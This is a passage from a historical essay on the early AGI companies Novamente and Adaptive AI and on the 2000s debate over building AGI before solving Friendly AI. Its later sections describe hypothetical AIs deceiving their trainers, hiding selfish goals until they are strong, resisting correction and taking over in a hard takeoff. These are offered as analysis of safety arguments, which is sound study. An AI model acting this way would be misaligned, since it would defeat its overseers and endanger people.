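A pet can deduce that bringing back the ball will please its owner, but it also needs a program for fetching the ball. The engine was to find such programs with MOSES, a method that Moshe Looks described in his 2006 doctoral thesis at Washington University.

MOSES combines evolutionary programming with statistics. In ordinary evolutionary programming, a computer generates many small programs, scores each on a task, alters and recombines the best ones, and repeats. Most random changes break a program, so many trials are wasted. MOSES also uses statistics to find what the successful programs have in common. If nearly all the best programs for fetching a ball walk to it before trying to grab it, the computer can give most new candidates that feature and use its trials to test the parts that are still uncertain.

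A third component directed the system's attention. A network with a million statements contains about half a trillion pairs that a reasoning process could try to combine, and nearly all of them are pointless. If the system can pick out the 100 statements that matter at the moment, fewer than 5,000 pairs remain. Goertzel's solution was a simulated economy with two currencies, one for short-term importance and one for long-term importance. The engine recorded which processes had worked on which Atoms and used this record to build Hebbian links, which guided attention. The economy also had to assign credit by identifying which earlier steps to reward when something went well.

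Goertzel expected these methods to make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, a pet controlled by a finished system might learn to fetch by first focusing on the owner, the ball and the goal of getting praise. PLN works backward from the goal and infers that praise probably follows when the ball is at the owner's feet. MOSES searches for a program that gets the ball there, while PLN predicts which candidates are worth trying, so the pet needs fewer attempts. When one succeeds, the Atoms involved gain importance and new links form between them, which should make the next trick easier to learn. Another process can detect a group of Atoms that repeatedly become important together and create a new Atom to represent the group.

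Goertzel called these movements forward and backward synthesis. In the forward direction, the system combines what it has and sees what follows, and in the backward direction, it looks for something that would produce a desired result. He conjectured that a mind's sense of self would emerge from constant movement between the two.

Goertzel acknowledged that the plan had a drawback. He thought AGI was very unlikely to come from connecting the best existing programs, because the parts had to be designed in detail with the behaviour of the whole in view. But if the intelligence lies in how the parts cooperate, engineers can learn fairly little from testing them separately. They have to finish most of the system before they find out whether the central idea works, which is hard for a company that depends on winning one contract after another. Goertzel described the implementation as incomplete,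 partly because the team had to keep settling details that the overall design left open.

His example of a task for the finished system was an Easter egg hunt, in which an AI repeatedly hides and searches for eggs with others. To do this, it has to see, move, remember, and guess what the other players are thinking. The system could not yet handle the more social parts. His long-term aim was an artificial scientist that would read data from the internet and make discoveries with human colleagues. He justified starting with egg hunts by hypothesizing that science needs no mental mechanisms beyond those required to hunt eggs in a flexible and self-aware way.

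### Peter Voss starts Adaptive AI

Voss had already built a business-software firm in South Africa, taking it from nothing to 400 people and a stock market listing in seven years, according to CXOTalk's *Peter Voss, Aigo.ai*. According to *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, Faggella's interview with him, he then sold the firm and spent about ten years studying intelligence.

In a message in December 2001, Voss tried to attract staff by offering shares, part-time work and work from home. He thought his engine would probably be the first of its kind. Thirteen days later, in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, Voss (2001) invited potential partners, employees and investors to one-day sessions in San Diego, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where he planned to explain his business plans and his "AGI model (artificial general intelligence)".

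By 23 December 2001 Voss was using both the full term and the abbreviation, while Goertzel remembers Shane Legg suggesting the term in about 2002. In the small dispute over who coined it, the emails therefore support Voss's date of 2001, but they do not show whether he thought of the phrase himself. Legg may already have been part of the conversation, since he worked with Voss on an essay the following year.

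Adaptive AI was also short of money. In December 2002, *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss, 2002) advertised for one or two full-time people in Los Angeles to design and run training tasks for the system. The pay was mostly "equity and satisfaction", with a little cash.

### A system that learns from its surroundings

Voss (2002) set out the design that August in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the book Goertzel and Pennachin were editing. He judged a general intelligence by how well it acquires knowledge and skills, and gave little weight to how much it already has. He therefore considered loading a computer with facts mostly wasted effort, because a system that could learn would collect them itself and keep them up to date.

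He also thought that most of the difficulty lay below the human level. In his view, evolution needed only modest changes to get from higher animals to people, so a program that could learn like an ape or a small child would be most of the way to human-level intelligence. He considered robotics, language and formal logic a "costly sideshow" at this stage, and expected abstract thought to develop later from the same basic abilities. This is close to Goertzel's hypothesis about eggs and science. Both men expected that getting from childlike learning to adult thought would require no major new invention.

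The design had three main parts. "Probes" let the system sense and act, and programmers could plug in new ones for images, sound, text or movement. A central network stored everything the system learned. Control software ran the cycle of sensing, learning and acting.

Suppose the system sees a red ball. A probe turns the image into a list of measurements, such as colour, size and shape, and the network compares this list with its stored patterns, each of which has a tolerance. If the ball's measurements fall within a stored pattern's tolerance, the system merges the two by shifting the pattern slightly toward the new measurements. Otherwise it stores a new pattern, and over time it deletes patterns that prove unimportant. The network grows denser where the system's input varies a lot, an idea Voss took from Growing Neural Gas, an existing type of neural network.

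Patterns that occur together or one after another become linked. After recognising one, the system recognises the others more quickly, so a dog already in view helps it identify a ball glimpsed in a garden. The system learns actions from a teacher or by trying things at random, and rewards strengthen the link between a situation and the action that worked in it.

Voss emphasized attention for much the same reason as Goertzel. The world contains far more detail than any program can process. Programmers usually handle this by selecting and cleaning the data in advance, which, he pointed out, relies on their own intelligence rather than the program's. His system had to decide for itself where to look and how closely. One special probe pointed inward so that the system could monitor and adjust its own settings, such as how readily it explored. He expected it to eventually understand its own design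 well enough to improve it deliberately, which made his project a seed AI as well.

The prototype lived in a two-dimensional virtual world and ran on one ordinary PC. Voss reported that it could process several complex patterns a second against more than a million stored features. He planned three tests:

- A security monitor would watch a building, learn what normal looks like simply by observing it, learn minor problems from examples, and raise the alarm at anything else.
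- A sight assistant would move a virtual eye on spoken command and name at least 100 objects that a trainer had taught it.
- A maze explorer would find out by experience which objects helped or hurt it, and learn tricks as a dog does.

He admitted that other programs had done all these things many times. The novelty would be one system doing all three without task-specific programming. This was a good test of generality, and a harder one than it looks, because a programmer can easily help by adjusting settings between tasks, which he also ruled out. The essay contains no scores for any of the three.

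### Voss's criticism of Novamente

Voss and Legg co-wrote the essay's section on other research. Legg knew Goertzel's earlier design from working at Webmind. They regarded Novamente as probably the closest project to theirs, because it also aimed at general intelligence, but they objected that it mixed a learning network with hand-written reasoning systems.

If programmers write the rules for handling concepts, some of the meaning of those concepts comes from the programmers. A system might hold the statement "cats are animals" and draw correct conclusions from it without connecting it to the sight or sound of a cat. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Voss and Legg also expected such a system to fail in situations its designers had not foreseen. They thought a2i2 avoided both problems because all its knowledge would come from experience. Elsewhere in the essay, Voss objects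 to evolving programs, one of Novamente's main methods, on the grounds that it needs more data or trials than everyday problems provide and produces results that are hard to understand.

The criticism was stronger in 2002 than five years later. By 2007 Goertzel was teaching his system in AGISim, a simulated three-dimensional world, so that it would connect words such as "ball" to things it had seen and handled. He now agreed with much of Voss's view about where an AI should start. PLN's rules were still written by hand, but they describe how to combine probabilities and contain no facts about particular things such as cats, so the system has to learn those facts from experience.

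Voss's alternative was also incomplete. He said that deduction, language and problem solving would be added later, growing out of the basic abilities, but he said little about how. He had a plausible account of perception but had hardly begun on reasoning, while Goertzel had trouble connecting his detailed theory of reasoning to the world.

### From research to telephone calls

Voss had warned in his essay that "commercial considerations hijack a project's direction" at some AGI companies. This later happened to his own.

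The company completed its first engine in 2008 and went into business automating telephone calls through a new company, SmartAction. The Lifeboat Foundation dates the launch to 2008, though CXOTalk gives 2009. Most people dislike reaching a computer when they call a company, and Voss told Faggella that his product would make them "hate it less".

In Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, Voss said that selling the technology helped validate his approach but also shifted the company's focus entirely to solving particular problems for customers. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he said. The research resumed in early 2014, when he formed a separate company, AGI Innovations, to pursue it.

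He told Faggella that this happens because customers want good results soon, and writing human knowledge directly into the program is always a quicker and cheaper way to get them. Engineers building a machine to book appointments, for example, could improve the general learning system until it can work out how appointments work, or they could write the booking rules in a few weeks. They choose to write the rules every time, and after enough such choices the product has very little general intelligence left.

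In 2002, Voss thought a general engine would have a commercial advantage because users could teach it new jobs without paying programmers. He predicted that even early prototypes might lead to many practical applications. After several years of selling a general engine, he concluded that narrow systems are preferable until a general one gets close to the human level. This is a serious problem for a business that relies on revenue to fund its research, because generality brings in money only when that research is nearly finished.

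### How paid work supported and displaced the research

The two companies handled this problem differently. Novamente did contract work for many clients alongside its research, which slowed the research. Goertzel complained on SL4 in 2004 that consulting was far too slow a way to pay for AGI, and he had conceded from the start that much of the work of building and selling gene-analysis software would not advance real AI. But a client that hires a company for six months to help with its data does not usually control what the company does afterward. During these years, people around Novamente completed Looks's thesis, the PLN book and the experiments in AGISim.

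At a2i2, by contrast, research came first. Voss kept costs down by paying people mainly in shares, and the company had about seven years to concentrate on its engine. Once it had a product that customers wanted, its research stopped for roughly five years. A successful product requires more work than a contract because customers keep asking for improvements and the company depends on keeping those customers.

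Voss eventually used his telephone business to fund research at AGI Innovations, keeping the two separate so that customers could not set the research agenda. As a source of steady income for AGI, this worked better than anything Goertzel managed in the 2000s, but it took more than a decade and involved a long interruption.

Virtual pets were Goertzel's attempt to avoid the choice. A pet that learns is more appealing than one that follows a script, so customers might have paid for the ability he was trying to develop. The idea was sensible, and probably the best match between product and research that either company found. But a pet does not need to be very clever to be charming, and a games company could have met much of the demand with scripted animals. By 2008 Novamente had a demonstration but no product on sale, so it had not yet tested whether customers would pay for a pet that learned.

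### What ran by 2008

Novamente's engine controlled a simulated humanoid in AGISim. Goertzel reports that his team was teaching it to play fetch and tag, find objects and recognise them by name, and that the part of the design they had built succeeded at various simple learning tasks. The team also showed a virtual pet at the first conference on AGI, in Memphis in March 2008. PLN was a worked-out theory with an early implementation, and MOSES was working software supported by a doctoral thesis.

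None of this tested Goertzel's main claim, that the parts would produce general intelligence once they worked together. Programmers can easily write a script that plays fetch, so the demonstration would have counted as progress toward AGI only if the system had used what it learned from fetch on a quite different task. Goertzel said he expected this but did not report that it had happened. He and his colleagues were also the main source of information about what the system could do.

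There is less technical evidence for a2i2, but better commercial evidence. Voss said the first engine was complete in 2008, and companies paid for a version of it to answer their calls. This shows that the technology was useful, but it is little evidence that it was general, since by his own account the pressure to please customers pushed the product toward hand-written knowledge. The product also relied on conversation, one of the abilities he had meant to leave until after animal-level learning.

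By 2008 Voss had a product and had stopped working on his general design. Goertzel had no mass-market product and was still looking for a way to finish his own general design. That year he released part of Novamente's code as OpenCog.

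## The case for building AGI first and learning safety from it

Goertzel made his full case for building AGI first in October 2010, two years after OpenCog's launch. When he had recently blogged about his AI project, many comments came from readers influenced by the Singularity Institute who hoped it would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure of safety meant "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel (2010) answered them at length in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity but denied that this was likely, and he thought that refusing to build it was dangerous too.

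### Why the builders did not want to wait

Many people die every day, and Goertzel expected an advanced AGI to help cure diseases and lengthen lives. He also believed that biotechnology, nanotechnology and even narrow AI could each end humanity, and that people might be unable to manage them unaided. Voss had said much the same in a lecture in Florida in December 2005. Voss (2006) cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of existential risks, which are dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, and suggested that AGI could provide tools to prevent them.

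On this view, waiting to build AGI is also dangerous, because other technologies could end humanity in the meantime. Suppose that they have a 1% chance of doing so each year, and that a safe AGI would remove this danger. Waiting twenty years for a better theory of safety then carries an 18% chance of extinction. If the theory reduces the chance that AGI kills everyone from 30% to 10%, waiting is still slightly better, because humanity's overall chance of survival rises from 70% to about 74%. If the theory only reduces it from 20% to 10%, the chance of survival falls from 80% to about 74%, and it would have been better to build at once. These numbers are invented, and Goertzel offered none of his own. To justify building first, he needed to establish either that AGI is not very dangerous to begin with or that theory written in advance would not make it much safer, and he believed both.

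He also thought that other people would build AGI whatever he did. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, a 2007 paper from Novamente, Bugaj and Goertzel argued that nobody could reliably identify every dangerous person or organisation, let alone keep them all away from AGI permanently. They concluded that people who wanted ethical AGI should get on with creating and teaching it. Voss expected legal limits on AGI to be "largely ineffective". If they were right, a careful team that stopped work would mainly make it more likely that a less careful one built AGI first.

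Another part of the argument was that nobody in 2010 had an AGI to examine, so anyone writing a theory of its safety had to guess how it would learn and what its goals would look like internally. Goertzel wanted to build weak systems first, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters, robot butlers and helpers for scientists, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers could, for example, teach an artificial toddler to share its toys, then see whether it still shared with strangers or when its teacher had left the room. They could repeat the experiment with a different goal system and compare the results. Goertzel expected a theory of AGI ethics to come out of experiments like these, as theories in other sciences have.

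Humanity would then decide together what to do next. It might go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause because the risks looked too great, or build what Goertzel called an "AGI Nanny". He described it in a separate essay as a powerful but limited AGI that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to create a better singularity.

The plan is reasonable, but its last step fits poorly with the claim that others will build AGI anyway. If humanity cannot halt technological progress, it will struggle to pause after the toddlers turn out badly. Pausing may even be harder by then, since working toddlers would show every other laboratory that AGI is possible. The Nanny is meant to enforce the pause. But a machine able to restrain every AI project in the world would itself have to be safe, and its builders would need much of the theory that the pause was supposed to give them time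 to develop.

### Open development

Goertzel wanted all this work to happen "carefully and openly". Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had argued in the 2008 paper *Open Source AI* that open development brings wider oversight. If anyone can read a program's source code, outsiders can find mistakes that its developers missed, and its owners will struggle to hide whose interests it serves. In December 2020, after the *Guardian* published an article about DeepMind, Hibbard was still pointing readers of his website, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, to the paper.

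Public code reveals less about a learning system than about ordinary software. Anyone who read the source code of Novamente's engine would have seen how it formed and scored its Atoms, but not which goals and concepts a particular copy had learned from its teachers. Outsiders would also need access to the trained system to find those out.

Publishing the code also gives it to people with bad intentions, and Goertzel wrote in 2010 that he worried much more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction than about a hard takeoff. He evidently thought the extra scrutiny was worth that risk. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) accepted that no method was likely to guarantee a friendly AGI, but argued that developers could make a good outcome more likely without holding back the work.

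### What the builders wrote about ethics before 2008

Critics often said that AGI builders gave Friendly AI little priority, though Goertzel had at least thought about it. *Corrigendum* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), which supplies the reference list for their survey of catastrophic AGI risk, lists four of his essays on the subject from 2002 to 2006. His paper with Bugaj followed in 2007.

The earliest of these essays is surprisingly close to the Institute's worries. In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) asked why an AGI should value people in particular. He reasoned that it might be able to create beings as complex as us with hardly any effort, in which case we could not expect it to value us very much. He called the question difficult, then listed the values he hoped AGIs would hold, admitting that they were imprecise and would often conflict.

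In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) considered the much larger question of how to manage technology and society up to the singularity. He compared AGI with other dangers, discussed who or what should act as the singularity's steward, and proposed an AI that respects people's choices. By 2006 he was writing about how the world's complexity limits any notion of AI friendliness, so he had doubted guarantees of friendliness for several years before he wrote the Scary Idea post.

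Bugaj and Goertzel dealt with the more practical matter of how to teach an AGI ethics. They proposed five principles, which they wanted people and machines alike to follow:

- Act in ways that you would be happy for others to copy.
- Act so that others can understand your principles.
- Do not expect anyone to follow a principle without having seen many examples of it.
- Follow principles that you would want as universal laws.
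- Keep your principles roughly consistent with one another.

They conceded that nobody can satisfy all five at once, so a machine would have to learn to balance them by living among others, as people do. They objected to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must obey people, which they considered a call for slavery, and feared that an oppressed AGI might take revenge. They also saw a danger in their own method, because a machine that learns by imitation would copy its teachers' hypocrisy and aggression too, and the results could be much worse than with a child.

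Voss placed more trust in reason. He said in his 2005 lecture that an AGI would inherently have many moral virtues, because honesty and integrity are by-products of rationality. He had spent some time trying to work out a moral system on a rational basis, which partly explains his confidence. He thought people start wars and smaller conflicts even though "we all desire the long-term outcome of people being happy". In his view, an AGI would understand the consequences of its actions and ours, and could even whisper a warning to someone about to lose their temper.

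Voss's argument works for a machine that already has the goal of making people happy, since such a machine will do less harm if it can see further ahead. But foresight only helps an agent achieve its own goals. A machine with a different goal could predict exactly how its plans would hurt people and carry them out anyway. Similarly, honesty benefits people because they depend on one another's trust, but a machine far more powerful than us might not depend on ours. Goertzel asked in 2002 why an AGI should value people, which is a good objection to Voss's argument, and Voss does not answer it in his lecture.

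Signs that these ideas changed what the two companies did are harder to find. The best candidate is imitative learning, an important part of Novamente's design. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had argued that creating AGI is unethical because the first AGIs will be badly made and may suffer in ways we cannot understand. Bugaj and Goertzel replied that a machine built to learn by imitation could communicate its states of mind to people, so they would notice if it suffered. But they added that such a machine would probably also be the easiest to build, because it would be the easiest to instruct, so they already had an engineering reason to choose this design. They also recommended on ethical grounds that AGIs be taught in social surroundings, which suited Novamente's plan at the time to sell virtual pets.

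There is even less sign of an effect on schedules and budgets. Voss did say that a core group of advisers was trying to think ahead and guide the technology well. But the companies advertised for investors, programmers and people to train the system, and the delays that Goertzel and Voss described came from a lack of money or from customer demands. In the same year that he doubted whether an AGI would value people, Goertzel was recruiting on SL4 for a design that he said could start a hard takeoff.

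The charge is mostly fair to the companies but unfair to Goertzel as a writer. The builders could reply that they meant to learn safety from early AGIs and did not have one yet. Their engine could barely play fetch, so it gave them little to study. That is a good excuse for spending nothing on experiments, but it does not explain why neither man seems to have said in advance what result would make him stop.

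### Goertzel's version of the Scary Idea

Goertzel gave the name "the Scary Idea" to the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He complained that he could not find a clear argument for it, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics. He put together an argument himself from four premises, and accepted that it made sense for anyone who believed those premises.

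One premise is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages harming others. He gave a better answer in January 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director. Goertzel objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He and others wanted to give an AGI goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like architecture, raise it with care, and make it part of society.

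The argument also assumes that human values are complex and fragile, so that an AGI with roughly human values would soon come to have little respect for them. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, because they have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and will keep changing with technology. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since those changes all took place in people with human brains, emotions, and childhoods. A machine without these could differ from us in ways that no culture has.

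Another premise of the argument is that a hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and that people would have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. His whole plan depended on this, because artificial toddlers are safe to study only if they remain toddlers for long enough. Someone who expects a toddler to improve itself into a superintelligence within days will not want anyone to build it.

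The last premise is that a hard takeoff will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably friendly design. Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how probable this was, and that it would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems. He insisted that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

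He was right about that, and it sufficiently answers commenters who treated his work as mass murder. It is less good as a reason to go ahead, because someone with no strong sense of a probability cannot be confident that it is low. Even a 10% chance of killing everyone would be a strong reason to slow down.

Goertzel added that most well-informed futurists who knew the Institute's views rejected the Scary Idea, and named Robin Hanson, Ray Kurzweil and Bostrom. Within five years, Bostrom had become an awkward ally. In an article on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) described him as wanting advanced AI to be heavily regulated and perhaps restricted to a small set of government-approved researchers.

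### Whether anyone could prove an AGI safe

Goertzel also doubted that a provably safe AGI was feasible. He argued that a mathematical proof applies to a real computer only under certain assumptions, including the current laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise. He added, partly as a joke, that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before they eat us. This argument against proofs is the weakest part of his case. Engineers also rely on current physics when they calculate whether a bridge will stand, and their calculations still protect people from most bad bridges.

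Goertzel's second reason is much stronger. Even if mathematicians could prove that an AGI with a certain architecture will always pursue a goal G, the proof would be useful only if they could write friendliness to humans as a precise G, and nobody knows how. Human values are vague and keep changing, and people learn them mostly through practice and empathy rather than from definitions. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI could work out humanity's values by a method he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which Goertzel considered good science fiction but completely infeasible. Goertzel thought people would do better to pass on their values by living with an AGI, although he admitted that this process does not lend itself to guarantees.

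Third, Goertzel suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing resources must be unpredictable to some extent. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might lead to a provably safe AGI, and he thought it came closer to that goal than anything the Institute had published. But GOLEM needed far too much computation to build.

The difficulty of defining G is also a problem for his own plan, since a researcher who cannot define friendliness cannot fully test for it. Experiments have an advantage because people can usually recognise cruelty without a definition, but they can recognise it only in the situations they think to test.

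Even if nobody can prove that an AGI is safe, it doesn't follow that building one without a proof is safe. If Goertzel is right about proofs and the Institute is right about the danger, the sensible conclusion is that nobody should build advanced AGI at all. His doubts about proof therefore support building it only if his answers to the four premises also hold.

### Replies on LessWrong

Within days, readers were discussing the post on LessWrong, a site where many of the Institute's supporters gathered. Some shared Goertzel's frustration. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, posted on 1 November 2010, quoted his remark about what is possible and what is likely, and asked someone convinced of the Scary Idea to state their probabilities and explain how they arrived at them.

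Commenters in the main LessWrong discussion debated whether an intelligent machine would be kind. One who leaned toward Goertzel's side argued that a very intelligent machine would cooperate with people because a partnership of unlimited length is worth more than anything it could gain by destroying them. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still let the secretary type, because an hour of her time is worth more in the operating theatre.

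Vladimir Nesov replied that this principle only compares trading with people to ignoring them. A powerful machine could also take people apart and use the material to make something more productive. If that takes few resources, the machine gains more from it than from trade. Economists can leave this option out because surgeons cannot turn their secretaries into better secretaries.

Nesov's point defends the premise that most possible minds would be dangerous to us, without assuming that they hate anyone. It also answers Voss, because a perfectly rational machine could make this calculation. However, it applies only to a machine strong enough to convert people against their will. An artificial toddler would not be that strong, so the point barely weakens Goertzel's plan unless a hard takeoff is also likely.

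Frank Adamek objected to the idea of raising an AGI with care, in a comment that one LessWrong reader quoted approvingly. He wrote that what you can teach a mind depends on the mind, and that tigers sometimes bite off the arms of people who have looked after them for years. Goertzel could answer that he was proposing a roughly human-like mind, but they could still disagree about how human-like it would have to be for this approach to work.

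After the 2012 dialogue, Kaj Sotala, who worked for the Institute, wrote a careful reply in the draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. He conceded that Goertzel had a valid complaint about random minds, but argued that even an AGI with friendly-looking goals, a roughly human-like architecture and a caring upbringing would very probably turn out unfriendly.

Sotala assumed that people would sooner or later lose control of the AGI's goals and behaviour. After that, it would do what we want only if its goals rested on concepts very similar to ours. But we cannot fully define our everyday concepts, and many different concepts fit the same examples of human behaviour. Suppose an artificial toddler learns to keep people safe, and its teachers praise it whenever it prevents an injury. It may have learned our idea of safety, or that people should never be able to move.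 Both ideas produce the same behaviour in the nursery. Sotala thought that a machine without our inborn biases would most likely learn the wrong one, and that its teachers could not simply look inside it to check.

This argument supports the premises that values are fragile and that an AGI which only seems friendly will not stay friendly after a takeoff. It does not depend on the takeoff being fast. It is much better than the argument about random minds because it concerns the machine Goertzel wanted to build.

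One reader asked why a superintelligence with the goal "make people happy" would not work out what its programmers had meant and do that. Sotala answered that an AGI does not interpret its programming as an instruction from someone else. Hungry people do not ask what evolution was trying to achieve before they eat. Similarly, an AGI could fully understand what its programmers had intended and have no desire to do it. The reader then pointed out that Google Maps already picks the destination people mean when they ask for McDonald's, and Sotala wrote that he had not yet had time to reply. His claim that even subtle differences in concepts will quickly have drastic results is weaker than the rest of his case. People also differ in what they mean by "safe" or "fair", and they mostly get along, though none of them is powerful enough to impose a definition on everyone else.

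A later LessWrong post, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, gave Goertzel more credit. It said that if the takeoff were slow, early AGIs could help people work out safety, either as test subjects or as research assistants, as Goertzel and Pitt had urged. It also suggested that the people building such systems might be better placed to develop their safety mechanisms, while the Institute concentrated on the formal theory that nobody else was working on.

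## The case for solving Friendly AI before building

Goertzel complained in 2010 that he himself had to assemble the argument against him. Yudkowsky had spread it across a book-length treatise in 2001, years of mailing-list messages, a chapter on AI and global risk that he was circulating in draft by June 2006, and a series of blog essays in 2008. Much of it concerned the plan to learn safety by raising a young AI, which Yudkowsky thought could seem to be working until the AI killed everyone.

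### Why kindness would not come free

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky traced human aggression and jealousy to our ancestors' competition for food and mates. He argued that a program has no such ancestors, so we shouldn't expect it to be cruel by default. In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, an archive of his messages, Goertzel (2001) accepted this argument after reading an early version of the paper and agreed that AIs would probably be "vastly mentally healthier than humans".

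But human sympathy evolved too, so the same reasoning gives no grounds for expecting kindness. A mind with neither would treat people according to whether they helped or hindered its goals. Yudkowsky, like Nesov later, expected a selfish superintelligence to gain more by converting people into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, than by trading with them.

He also argued that nobody would give an AI good values by luck, because a moral AI must contain a "critical string", the information that specifies what people would count as moral, and this string is too long to arise by chance. If it were only 100 binary digits long, a random guess would be right about once in 10³⁰ tries. He thought that even an AI that spared us, but left us wishing for a billion years that someone had written it slightly differently, would need a string too long to occur accidentally.

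Goertzel later pointed out that nobody was planning to guess at random. Yudkowsky allowed for another route, transferring the string from people who already have it. Goertzel's plan to teach an artificial toddler to be good was an attempt at this, so the argument about chance counts against it only if teaching tends to transfer the wrong thing.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of this concerned Bill Hibbard, who suggested in 2001 building superintelligent machines to recognise and value expressions of human happiness. In his chapter, Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might cover the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He also retold a story, probably apocryphal, about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the test photographs, but the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had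 only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

Hibbard was annoyed, and in *Reply to AIRisk* he called the example contradictory because it required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Sotala's distinction between understanding and wanting answers this natural objection. A machine that acquired the wrong value while it was still weak could later learn the difference between the faces and still have no reason to care about it.

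Yudkowsky said he had singled out Hibbard only because Hibbard had published his proposal, and that many other AI researchers had made similar mistakes. He thought the problem applied generally to reinforcement and supervised learning, in which a system learns from rewards or from labelled examples. Yudkowsky complained that a critic could always appeal to some other algorithm that somehow lacked the problem. Hibbard maintained that Yudkowsky had given particular examples but had not demonstrated a general problem. Hibbard was right that examples do not prove that every such system will fail, but they do show that a system can pass its tests for the wrong reason, which is much more worrying if its builders get only one attempt.

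### A failure that looks like success

In an exchange from around early 2003, Yudkowsky explained to Goertzel why there might be only one attempt. He asked Goertzel to imagine a programmer who believes that all morality is rational self-interest and that an AI can improve itself only slowly. The programmer therefore builds a completely selfish AI.

At first, the AI depends on the programmer for most of its information. He tells it that cooperation serves its interests and punishes it whenever it misbehaves, so it cooperates. It seems to be learning to be good, as his theory predicts, so he has no reason to change anything.

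Once the AI is clever enough, it works out that he is wrong about cooperation and about how fast it grows. He had to explain deception to teach it why selfish agents cooperate, so it also knows how to exploit him. It invents a pleasant theory about humans and AIs growing rich together and presents it as its current thinking. Then it offers to design a much better antibiotic if he lets it experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, it has converted the solar system into computronium. Yudkowsky thought this would take much less than a year, but he used that figure to allow for Goertzel's views on the speed of a takeoff.

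The example answers Goertzel's plan to experiment on toddler-level AIs, because a selfish AI and a kind one would behave the same way at that stage. Goertzel was willing to develop a systematic theory of AI morality if his experiments showed he needed one. Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel could not know whether he needed such a theory without already having it, because some basic mistakes produce no surprising results until it is too late.

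This is also why he thought Friendliness had to be part of the design from the start. Builders who tried to add it at the end would first have to notice that something was missing, and by then the AI might be able to stop them from making changes.

The weak point in the story is the period when the AI has begun to deceive people but is still bad at it. A team that caught it in a clumsy lie would have a good warning and could stop. This period may last for years if the AI improves slowly, but in a hard takeoff it might last an afternoon. Goertzel said much the same in May 2003, when he described the disagreement over whether to expect a hard or soft takeoff as the most important point in a dispute on SL4.

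### The argument over Novamente

Their disagreement began amicably. Around October 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he and Goertzel had been trading comments on Friendly AI and were waiting to read more of each other's designs. Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI that grew slowly and still operated within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least worth designing for.

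In January 2001, Goertzel was more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the long run. He guessed that even AIs programmed to be warm toward people would end up indifferent to them. Most people find other people more interesting than animals, and he thought AIs would likewise prefer one another's company, until friendliness to humans was "number 5,347 on their priority list". Yudkowsky asked why a Friendly AI would copy itself, or let its copies' goals change, if it could foresee that this would end badly. Goertzel answered that an AI might clone itself with a small modification to see whether it was an improvement. His experiments with evolutionary methods had also taught him that the starting point hardly matters after enough generations. He strongly suspected that the first AIs able to copy themselves would want friendly offspring, but he doubted that the ninety-ninth generation still would.

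He was less troubled by this than Yudkowsky would have been. A few days earlier, he had written that what he valued most in humanity was intelligence, love, compassion and creativity, and that he believed these would continue to blossom in "post-human life-forms". So the two men may have disagreed about what would count as a disaster, as well as how likely one was.

Yudkowsky then asked Goertzel to describe Novamente's goals. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* had proposed a goal hierarchy with Friendliness at the top. The AI would have other goals, such as getting money or a faster processor, only if it expected them to serve Friendliness. It would judge changes to its own code by the same standard. Goertzel (2002) replied in *Novamente goal system* that Novamente had no built-in hierarchy but could approximate one. Its programmers would constantly activate a goal called MaximizeFriendliness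 and encourage the system to link its other goals to it as special cases.

He doubted this would last. If the AI made a small mistake while rewriting itself and became slightly worse at judging what is friendly, it would judge its next rewrite by this worse standard, and so on. If each rewrite preserved 99% of the original idea and nothing corrected the errors, only about 37% would survive a hundred rewrites. Goertzel did not think forbidding the AI to change its concept of friendliness would help, because in Novamente a concept gets its meaning from its links to thousands of others, and those would change too. The best remedy he could think of was to keep the system in constant contact with friendly people, since people who talk to one another tend to keep the same concepts, but he admitted this might not work.

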